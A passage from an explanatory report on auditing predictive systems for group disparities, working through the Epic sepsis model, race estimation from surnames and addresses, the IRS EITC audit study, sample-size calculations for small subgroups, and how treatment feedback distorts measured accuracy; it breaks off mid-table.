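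| Age | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |

The model's AUROC is lowest for the oldest patients. But with the same threshold of 25 for all ages, it missed 65% of sepsis cases in the youngest group and 33% in the oldest. Younger patients have a lower risk and get lower scores, so a smaller share of those with sepsis reach the threshold. Older patients get far more false alarms, so either group could argue that the model works worse for them.

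The racial differences were smaller. The model had a higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients (0.89 compared with 0.84) but a slightly lower sensitivity (60% compared with 63%). The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since there were only 77 cases among Black patients.

The measured sepsis rate depends on how researchers define and select cases. Sepsis was more common among Black patients than among patients overall in Kamran's data from Michigan (6.2% compared with 4.9%), but less common in Wong's data from the same medical center (2.8% compared with 4.1%). Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients and combined CDC and Medicare criteria, while Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 and included people who went home from the emergency department. Auditors who attribute differences in accuracy to sepsis rates need to check that those rates are right.

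### The first version's long life

Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Two of the three used Michigan hospitalizations from overlapping periods, so the studies are not fully independent. Results also varied so much between hospitals that the average poorly predicts the model's performance at any one of them.

Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. It added that independent researchers had validated the current sepsis model at four health systems, and that it already advised customers to test and customize models locally. The reply is a fair defense of version 2, but many hospitals had not switched to it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results became public, 95 organizations with 731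 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

### Planning a local check

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47 at Michigan, depending on when the researchers stopped counting scores. Anyone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can make the model look good or useless. A hospital's auditor should therefore write down the outcome definition, time cut-off, alert threshold and subgroups in advance. If the model is new, she can run it silently first, as Patel and colleagues advise.

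The outcome definition should suit the purpose of the alert, and repeating the analysis with a second definition shows how much the result depends on that choice. The evaluator also needs a rule for patients the model never had a chance to score, since dropping them makes the model look better. Reading a sample of records by hand is worthwhile because Sepsis-3 counts a case only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. It therefore omits patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert can itself prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case.

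She should set the time cut-off at the first order that suggests a clinician suspected sepsis, and also report the result with the cut-off at formal onset. These two times can be several hours apart. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. Still, version 2's typical warning at Emory came 1.9 hours before onset, which could be too late to change what an attentive doctor does.

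The auditor has to set the alert threshold using the hospital's own data. In Wong's study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold. The auditor can choose a threshold using records from one period and test it on records from a later one. She should report that threshold's miss rate and number of alerts per true case, which matter more to staff than AUROC.

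She should compare miss rates and false alarms across subgroups defined by cancer, multiple illnesses and route of admission, as well as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The clinical groups are usually easy to identify from diagnoses and admission records. Race can be harder to identify, and at Mass General Brigham it was unknown for 14% of encounters.

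## Finding out which group people belong to

A hospital that lacks race data for some patients can still compare the rest, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't record race for anyone. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the law often forbids organizations from collecting race data, to prevent direct discrimination. These bans also make it harder to find out whether a system that ignores race still harms one racial group more than another.

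Asking people is the most direct method, and it also works for disability or preferred language. But many decline to answer. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had fallen sharply at some agencies that made the question voluntary. Comparisons between groups will be wrong if the people who answer have different outcomes from those who don't.

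An auditor can also link her data to records that already list the trait. North Carolina's public voter files include race, for example, but they omit people who never registered. Disability benefit records omit disabled people who never applied.

If neither option works, she can estimate people's race from their names and addresses. This method can't identify disability, and it can't be used for a chatbot whose users are anonymous.

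### Estimating race from a surname and a neighborhood

The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which applies Bayes' rule to census data:

P(race | surname, neighborhood) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | neighborhood)

The calculation starts from the neighborhood's racial makeup, adjusts it by how common the surname is in each racial group, and scales the results to add up to 100%.

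Suppose 30% of a neighborhood's residents are Black, and a certain surname belongs to 4 in every 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 1,000 other Americans. Among 10,000 residents, about 12 of the 3,000 Black residents and 7 of the 7,000 others would have that name. A resident with the name would have a 12 in 19 (63%) chance of being Black. In a neighborhood where 5% of residents are Black, the chance would be 17%.

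The method assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near each other. The census name list also leaves out many minority surnames because it covers only surnames that appear at least 100 times, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

### How the estimates distort a gap

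Assigning each person to their most likely group can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the kidney network from the first section doesn't know who belongs to group B. It has 1,000 patients with kidney disease in one area, 80% of them in group B, and another 1,000 in a second area, 10% of them in group B. If it assigns patients to their most likely group based on area alone, it will count everyone in the first area as group B and everyone in the second as group A.

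The table shows the gap in miss rates, in percentage points, that the network would measure under three assumptions about why the tool misses people. In the top row, the tool misses 40% of group B and 30% of group A, wherever they live. In the middle row, it misses 40% of patients in the first area and 30% in the second, whatever their group. In the bottom row, the miss rate is 30%, plus five points for being in group B and five for living in the first area.

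| What raises the miss rate | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted by probability | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Area | 7.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| Both | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 12.1 |

Assigning people to their most likely group understates the gap in the top row because each area contains some people from the other group. It overstates the gap in the middle row because it treats the whole difference between areas as a difference between groups. In the bottom row, the two errors happen to cancel out. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) derives a general formula for the bias that these two effects produce.

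The last two columns use the probabilities themselves. With weighting, a patient who has an 80% chance of being in group B counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 of a person in group A. The other method plots the miss rate against the probability, fits a straight line, and extends it to 0% and 100%. In every row, the true gap lies between the two results or equals one of them.

The true gap falls within the range if the estimated probabilities of being in group B are calibrated and two other conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability, those in group B must have the bad outcome at least as often as those outside it. Second, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability must have the bad outcome at least as often as those with a lower one. If only one of these two conditions holds, the true gap can fall outside the range.

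An auditor can rely on different conditions instead. McCartan and his co-authors assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded traits. Their correction cut the error by up to 84% in a test on party registration in North Carolina. The assumption would fail if, for example, surname also indicated immigrant background and that background affected the outcome.

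### The tax audit study

The IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual tax returns. An audit can seriously hurt a low-income family even if the return is correct, because the IRS typically freezes the refund until the audit ends. Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends partly on which children live with them. An automated program selects most of the EITC returns to audit, and race is not one of its inputs.

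*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. It estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. Weighting by that probability gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a line to audit rates against that probability gave a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, or about one extra audit for every 100 Black taxpayers.

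To check the two conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million records to North Carolina voter files, which gave them self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants. Among people who did not claim the credit, the upper bound was less reliable, and the true gap in North Carolina slightly exceeded it. Results were similar in six other states, in four other tax years, and when the researchers estimated race from location alone. A more cautious method that doesn't need the two conditions could not establish which group the IRS audited more often.

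Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. More than two-thirds came from unequal audit rates between Black and other claimants. These shares depend on the method used to divide the gap, and other reasonable calculations attribute anywhere from 32% to 83% of it to those unequal rates.

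To find the cause, Elzayn and his co-authors needed data on errors in returns that the IRS had not chosen to audit. They used 71,878 returns that the IRS had selected at random for research and checked almost line by line. Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting could not explain the gap. They then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns to audit.

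| Returns selected for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

As with the Optum algorithm, much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. The IRS's main program for EITC audits looked for people who had claimed too much credit. These people had often claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim, and the researchers estimated that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had done so. Family structure probably contributes, because the rules generally prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest underpayments came mostly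 from unreported business income, and the taxpayers responsible were disproportionately not Black.

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. A program that identified credit overclaims perfectly would have produced a gap of 1.1 points, but the actual gap was 2.0. Uneven prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

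Looking for overclaimed credits is cheap. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. The study estimated that looking for total underreported tax instead would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, but that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost.

### What the IRS did

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also pointed to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. He promised that the IRS would use estimates of race only to study past audits, never to select new ones. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and that it would conduct substantially fewer EITC audits by mail.

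The main IRS division that audits Earned Income Tax Credit claims started 86,521 of these audits in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA). Cutting these audits narrows the overall racial gap in audit rates, measured in percentage points. But if the selection method stayed the same, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to be audited. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and began work on two pilots, one of which targets business expenses. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity and was waiting for most audits to close before reporting any results.

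*Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, identified a problem with how the IRS judges how well it selects audits. The IRS prefers audits that change the tax owed, but it counts a case as a change when the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Planning from past results could therefore direct more audits at people who don't answer letters, whether or not they owe anything.

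All six of GAO's recommendations were still open in January 2025. The Trump administration then closed the Treasury's Equity Hub, which likely stalled work on audit bias (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate*, 2025). In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

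### Groups that nobody listed in advance

The tax study compared Black taxpayers with everyone else, but the gap in audit rates was much larger for some combinations of traits. Among unmarried men who claimed the EITC with dependents, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men, at least twice the gap among all EITC claimants, measured the same way. In a hospital, the affected group might instead be defined by illness, such as patients with both cancer and kidney disease.

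An auditor can't list every combination of traits in advance, but software can search for groups with high error rates. One approach is to train a decision tree to predict which true cases the tool missed. The tree splits patients by whichever trait best separates missed cases from caught ones, then splits each part again. Parts with a high miss rate are candidate subgroups. The search can use only recorded traits, so if race is missing, it may pick out a few neighborhoods instead, which is still a useful lead.

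A search like this will also find groups whose high miss rates are due to chance. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 960 groups defined by three traits each. With 400 true cases, the average group has 50. Even if the tool misses 30% of cases in every group, about two of the 960 will show a miss rate of 50% or more by chance.

The remedy is to search one set of records for the worst groups and test those few on another, correcting for the number tested. If a group's 50% miss rate was a fluke, it will probably drop back toward 30% in the fresh data, whereas a real weakness should persist. The auditor can set aside half the records at the start or wait for new ones, but either way she needs more cases or more time.

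### Legal limits and privacy

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity and health. A new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It took effect with a package of amendments on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that developers of high-risk systems may use such data only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymized data would not work. They must limit its reuse, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a also extends the exception to developers and users of other AI systems. When harms take years to appear, an auditor may have to justify keeping the data long before she knows whether there is any bias to correct.

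The US has no equivalent general rule, and requirements vary by sector. Lenders must collect data on race for most mortgage applications, for example, but generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans. Researchers doing a retrospective study can estimate race instead of asking about it, as the IRS did. Federal agencies have had less support for such work since President Trump's executive orders, described in KFF's *Elimination of Federal Diversity Initiatives*, ended their diversity and equity programs.

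The privacy objection is that sensitive data can leak or be used to discriminate. The EU's data protection authorities raised such concerns about Article 4a while it was still a proposal. National Law Review reported that in January 2026 they asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

But withholding race from the IRS's selection program did not prevent the disparity, and measuring it required only totals for each group. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and addresses and gave the rest of the team anonymized results, and the matching to voter files took place in a separate, restricted environment. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) develops a similar approach for LinkedIn members, but warns that gaps based on estimated race can still be biased. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove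 it, because someone still has to hold the names.

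## Working out how many cases a subgroup comparison needs

Even when an auditor knows everyone's group, a difference in miss rates between groups may be due to chance. If a sepsis model's true miss rate is 30% in every group, it should miss about 11 cases in a group with 36, but it could easily miss 7 or 15.

### False alarms, missed differences and power

A statistical test can report a difference that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or miss one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the "5% level"). They also usually aim for 80% power, which means missing one in five real differences of the size they are looking for.

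Small groups have far fewer cases than that. With 36 cases and a comparison rate of 30%, a test at the 5% level detects a higher miss rate only if the model misses at least 17 cases, or 47%. If the group's true miss rate were 40%, the test would detect the difference only 24% of the time, and each detection would exaggerate the harm because the observed rate would be at least 47%. A looser test would catch more real differences but give more false alarms, so reducing both kinds of error requires more cases.

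To plan a comparison, the auditor chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and calculates how many cases that takes. The usual formula for two equal groups, given in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *n* is the number of cases needed in each group, *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Distinguishing a 40% miss rate from a 30% one takes 356 cases in each group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

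For a miss rate, *n* counts true cases, because a model can't miss sepsis in someone who doesn't have it. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give an example with a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. They needed 178 true cases to estimate its sensitivity precisely. Since 43% of patients deteriorated, 413 patients were enough. If only 1.6% of patients had the outcome, 178 cases would take about 11,000 patients.

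The smaller group matters most because the uncertainty in the gap comes from both groups:

standard error of the gap = √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

Suppose one group has 4,520 cases and a 30% miss rate, and the other has 36 cases and a 40% miss rate. Doubling the larger group would narrow the confidence interval for the gap by 0.2%, while doubling the smaller one would narrow it by 29%.

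### The sepsis counts

Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham using data collected from March 17 to August 31, 2024. The 198,494 encounters included 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, of which 4,520 were in White patients, 495 in Black patients, 209 in Asian patients and 36 in a group labeled "multiracial or other".

The rates here are hypothetical because the study didn't compare miss rates by race. But 30% is realistic. At one threshold in the study, the model missed 31% of sepsis cases among patients admitted through the emergency department.

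Suppose White patients' miss rate is 30%, and there are so many of them that this figure is effectively known. Then only the other group's sampling error matters, and the formula becomes simpler. To detect a 40% miss rate:

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)]² / 0.10²

*n* = [0.898 + 0.412]² / 0.01 ≈ 172 cases

The multiracial or other group had 36 cases in 5.5 months, or 6.5 a month, so collecting 172 would take about 26 months. By the same steps, detecting a 35% miss rate requires [0.898 + 0.401]² / 0.0025, or about 675 cases, which this group would take 103 months to collect.

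| Group | Sepsis cases in 5.5 months | Smallest miss rate those cases could detect | Time to detect 40% | Time to detect 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 495 | 36% | 1.9 months | 7.5 months |
| Asian | 209 | 39% | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Multiracial or other | 36 | 52% | 26 months | 8.6 years |

(All figures assume 80% power at the 5% level. Those for Black patients are slightly optimistic. White patients had only nine times as many cases, so the comparison rate isn't quite certain and the auditor would need about a tenth more.)

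Eight years is probably longer than the model will stay in use without changes. Even the 26-month result would be hard to interpret, because the category combines multiracial patients with American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. A high miss rate in one of these populations could go unnoticed in the combined average.

The wait also depends on the outcome label. The smallest group had 21 cases under the CDC's definition of sepsis and 10 under the Medicare-based one. At those rates, collecting 172 cases would take nearly four years under the first definition and nearly eight under the second.

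### Small increases and events nobody has seen

Detecting a diffuse harm requires far more people. Suppose a system raises a group's death rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. Putting these rates into the two-group formula gives [0.2825 + 0.1211]² / 0.001², or about 163,000 people in each group. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm and would include about 163 deaths caused by it (0.1% of 163,000). Even if one group's death rate were known exactly, the other group would need about 80,000 people.

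An auditor who has seen no harmful events in *n* people can still put an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n* on the risk. This is called the rule of three. If each person's risk is *r*, the chance of seeing no harmful events in *n* people is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 treated patients. If none had a liver problem, the upper 95% limit for the risk would be about 2.4 per 1,000.

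The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug-safety review, points out. If 10,000 people use a system with no serious events, the limit is 3 in 10,000. For a subgroup of 200, it is 3 in 200, or 1.5%.

The rule doesn't help much with events that also happen without the system. The painkiller researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added a comparison group. Finding no events also means little if nobody looked carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

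### Many groups and combinations of traits

Each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all equally, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test is then run at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it raises the number of cases needed to detect a 40% miss rate from 172 to 323. For the smallest group at Mass General Brigham, the wait grows from 26 months to about four years.

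A less strict option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) uses in its method for auditing clinical models. The auditor ranks the groups by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were involved. With 20 groups, she compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the second smallest with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. She finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, then flags that group and every group ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%, rather than limiting the chance of any false alarm. It suits a first screen, where a false alarm leads only to an investigation but a missed harm can continue for years. Checking the same accumulating data every month also produces more false alarms and needs its own correction.

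Combining traits makes the groups much smaller. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no traits, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Spread evenly over those groups, the 5,832 sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham would average about two per group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from US hospital records of patients with diabetes. Of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80.

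Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases in the comparison group, and the subgroup has only three cases. If the model is equally likely to miss a case in either group, it will miss all three 2.7% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction, so even missing all three isn't significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes, using the share of people who get an unfavorable decision.

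One proposed solution is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people a fairness check should protect. Patients in the "multiracial or other" group accounted for 1.1% of encounters at Mass General Brigham. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be 87 percentage points less accurate for these patients than for patients overall and still pass.

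Small groups also cause problems before anyone uses a model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, studied how many people developers need to estimate individuals' risks precisely. In one example, 795 patients would be enough by the usual criteria to build a model for kidney injury in intensive care, with ethnicity among its inputs. With that many patients, the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would average 35 percentage points wide for Asian patients and 13 for White patients. The overall average of 17 points would hide how wide the intervals were for Asian patients, because 72% of the patients were White.

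Narrowing the intervals for small subgroups can require many more participants. For a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the usual minimum was 453 participants. Narrowing every interval to 10 points would require 9,126, because one combination of risk factors occurred in only 1.2% of patients. Riley and colleagues concluded that the smaller number was probably adequate for a treatment threshold of 6%, because patients with that combination had a risk of about 49%, and even a wide interval would be well above the threshold. Leaving ethnicity out of the kidney model made precision similar across ethnic groups, but the model's estimates can still be wrong for one of those groups even if they are precise.

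### Doing more with few cases

Pooling several hospitals or companies is the most direct way to get more cases. Five health systems like Mass General Brigham could collect 172 cases in the smallest group in about five months. However, hospitals differ in their thresholds, patients and record-keeping, and pooling can create a gap that no single hospital has. Suppose one hospital misses 20% of cases in every group and another 40%. If 80% of group A's cases are at the first hospital and 80% of group B's are at the second, the pooled miss rates are 24% and 36%. Group B does get worse service, but the cause is the second hospital's high miss rate. The auditor should calculate the gap within each hospital before combining the results, and also report the pooled rates.

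Partial pooling, which statisticians do with hierarchical models, keeps the groups separate but pulls each estimate toward the overall average. The smaller the group, the stronger the pull:

estimate = overall rate + *w* × (group's observed rate − overall rate)

*w* = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose the overall miss rate is 30%, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of five points. One group has 16 misses in 36 cases, or 44%. The sampling variance of its rate is 0.30 × 0.70 / 36, or 0.0058, and the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. The weight on the group's own rate, *w*, is therefore 0.3, and the estimate is about 34%. With 495 cases, *w* would be about 0.85, so the estimate would keep about 85% of the group's observed difference from the overall rate.

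Herlihy and colleagues tested three methods of this kind on the diabetes records. All three were substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method also uses data from groups that share a trait, so the estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on other women and other Hispanic patients. It narrowed confidence intervals by up to 20%. Narrowing them that much by adding data would take about 56% more cases.

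The drawback of partial pooling is bias. If the model's true miss rate in that group of 36 is 44%, the partially pooled estimate will typically be about 34%. The method works well when groups are broadly similar, but it can understate the harm to a group that is unlike the others, so the auditor should publish the separate estimates as well.

A continuous measure can detect a shift with fewer cases because it keeps information that a yes-or-no outcome discards. The auditor can compare sepsis patients' average scores instead of counting how many reached the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, detecting a shift that raises the miss rate from 30% to 40% takes about 107 cases instead of 172. For the smallest group, that cuts the wait from 26 months to 16. But the average may also fall because scores drop among patients far above the threshold, who would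 still get an alert, so the auditor still has to check how many patients got no alert.

Measuring an earlier, more common outcome reduces the number of people needed even further. Detecting an increase from 10% to 11% takes about 14,750 people per group, compared with 163,000 for the same relative increase from 1% to 1.1%. For example, a hospital could count patients who got antibiotics late instead of patients who died. This helps only if the early outcome predicts the later one in every group. It might not if patients in one group got antibiotics on time but more often got the wrong ones.

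Reviewing a targeted sample by hand improves the quality of the data where cases are scarce. Dutta and colleagues checked their data queries and sepsis definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew the records evenly from all encounters, the chance of including a patient from the smallest group was about one in three. An auditor could instead read all 36 of that group's cases and a random 200 of the White patients' cases. The interval for the gap would be only about 7% wider than if she read all 4,520 of the White patients' cases. She could also read the records of patients in the small group who had no sepsis label but died or went to intensive care, which might reveal cases the label missed. Reviews take skilled staff time, and reviewers shouldn't know a patient's group or score. If the auditor samples some kinds of patients more heavily than others, she needs to weight the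 results accordingly, or the miss rate will be wrong.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* describes a model that predicts which patients a drug will help. The model was right for all four patients aged 40 or over in its validation data. A model that is wrong for 53% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of getting all four right, so the researchers were right to draw no conclusion about fairness.

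The same applies to less extreme results, such as the three-point lower sensitivity for Black patients that Tuttle and colleagues measured from 77 cases. Even if the White patients' figure were exact, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 8 points in Black patients' favor to 14 points against them, so the study doesn't show that the model works equally well for both groups.

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can come back clean because there is no disparity, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the result looks the same in each case. They compared 15 traits in simulated patients. How often a trait's gap reached significance correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap, and at 0.78 with its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect. A list of significant results therefore partly reflects which groups are large enough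 to test. As groups get smaller, they reach what *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls a resolution limit, where statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. An auditor should treat a non-significant result from such a group as unresolved.

The auditor can learn more from such a result by setting a limit of acceptable harm before seeing the data and comparing the whole confidence interval with it. Suppose the hospital decides that a group's miss rate must not exceed the White patients' 30% by more than ten percentage points. The table shows four hypothetical results.

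| Cases | Missed | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12 | +3 | −10 to +20 | Unresolved |
| 495 | 165 | +3 | −1 to +8 | Within the limit |
| 209 | 84 | +10 | +4 to +17 | Worse, but may be within the limit |
| 495 | 223 | +15 | +11 to +19 | Over the limit |

The first two groups have the same observed miss rate, and neither differs significantly from 30%. But the second result rules out a gap of ten points, and the first allows one twice that size. (These intervals use a method suited to small samples. Whittle and colleagues warn that the simplest formula is unreliable when there are few cases or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.)

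Showing that a gap is within the limit takes about as many cases as detecting one. If the group's true miss rate is 30%, the auditor needs about 165 cases for an 80% chance that the interval for the gap will stay below ten points. A limit of five points would take about 660 cases.

The limit is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of people. The smallest group at Mass General Brigham has about 78 sepsis cases a year, so a ten-point gap means about eight extra missed cases a year. For Black patients, the same gap means more than 100. A hospital might therefore choose a stricter limit for larger groups, where it can also check a strict limit sooner. Each patient in the smaller group would then have weaker protection.

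When the result is unresolved, someone still has to decide whether the system stays in use. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who assumes a model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who assumes it is not good enough for a group until the data show that it is. Suppose the standard is 70% sensitivity and a group has 36 cases. Under their formulas, the optimist would pass a model that caught only 21 of the cases, and the pessimist would fail one that caught 29.

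They note that the optimist's rule can discourage data collection, because a developer with few cases from a group is unlikely to fail. That disincentive didn't appear when they tested both rules on benchmark datasets, where results tended to improve with more data. But they used the added data to train the models, which made the models better. An auditor who only collects more outcomes doesn't improve the model, so the incentive to avoid collecting data may remain.

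The pessimist's rule could also do harm by denying a useful tool to a small group for years. Which rule is better depends on the harm a missed case can do and on how well patients would fare without the tool. Under either rule, the auditor should report the number of cases, the interval, the limit, the smallest gap the data could detect and the date when there should be enough cases for an answer.

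The interval accounts only for chance, though. Selection bias can make a comparison invalid no matter how many cases it includes, and equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing inequalities, according to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). With the Optum algorithm, for example, ten times as many cost records would have made the comparison more precise, but cost would still have been the wrong outcome to compare.

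## How using a system distorts the outcomes used to judge it

An auditor who measures the right outcome, knows the groups and has plenty of cases can still reach the wrong answer once people act on a system's output. While a hospital runs a model silently, its records show what happens to patients without the model's help. After launch, the model's alerts change who gets tested or treated, and therefore the records the auditor relies on. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes the data later used to judge or retrain it. The resulting error can go in either direction and can differ between groups.

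### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 200 of the others would deteriorate, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30% and a sensitivity of 60%. Staff treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations in that group. The records then show 150 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 200 among the rest. PPV appears to be 15% and sensitivity 43%, although the model is as accurate as before and has helped prevent 150 deteriorations. If the treatment always worked, both figures would be zero.

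Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

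The share of unflagged patients who stay well was unaffected. In the example above, it is 97.8% before and after launch. This holds only if the model influences care through its alerts alone. If nurses can also see the scores of unflagged patients, or if treating flagged patients takes staff away from the others, this share can change too.

### When staff respond differently to the same score

The distortion becomes a subgroup problem when staff act on alerts more often for one group than another. For a treatment that works equally well for everyone, and alerts that staff act on without regard to how sick each patient is:

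observed rate = true risk × (1 − share treated × share of outcomes the treatment prevents)

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. Treatment halves that risk. Staff act on 80% of the alerts in group A and 40% in group B, perhaps because group B's hospitals have fewer nurses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
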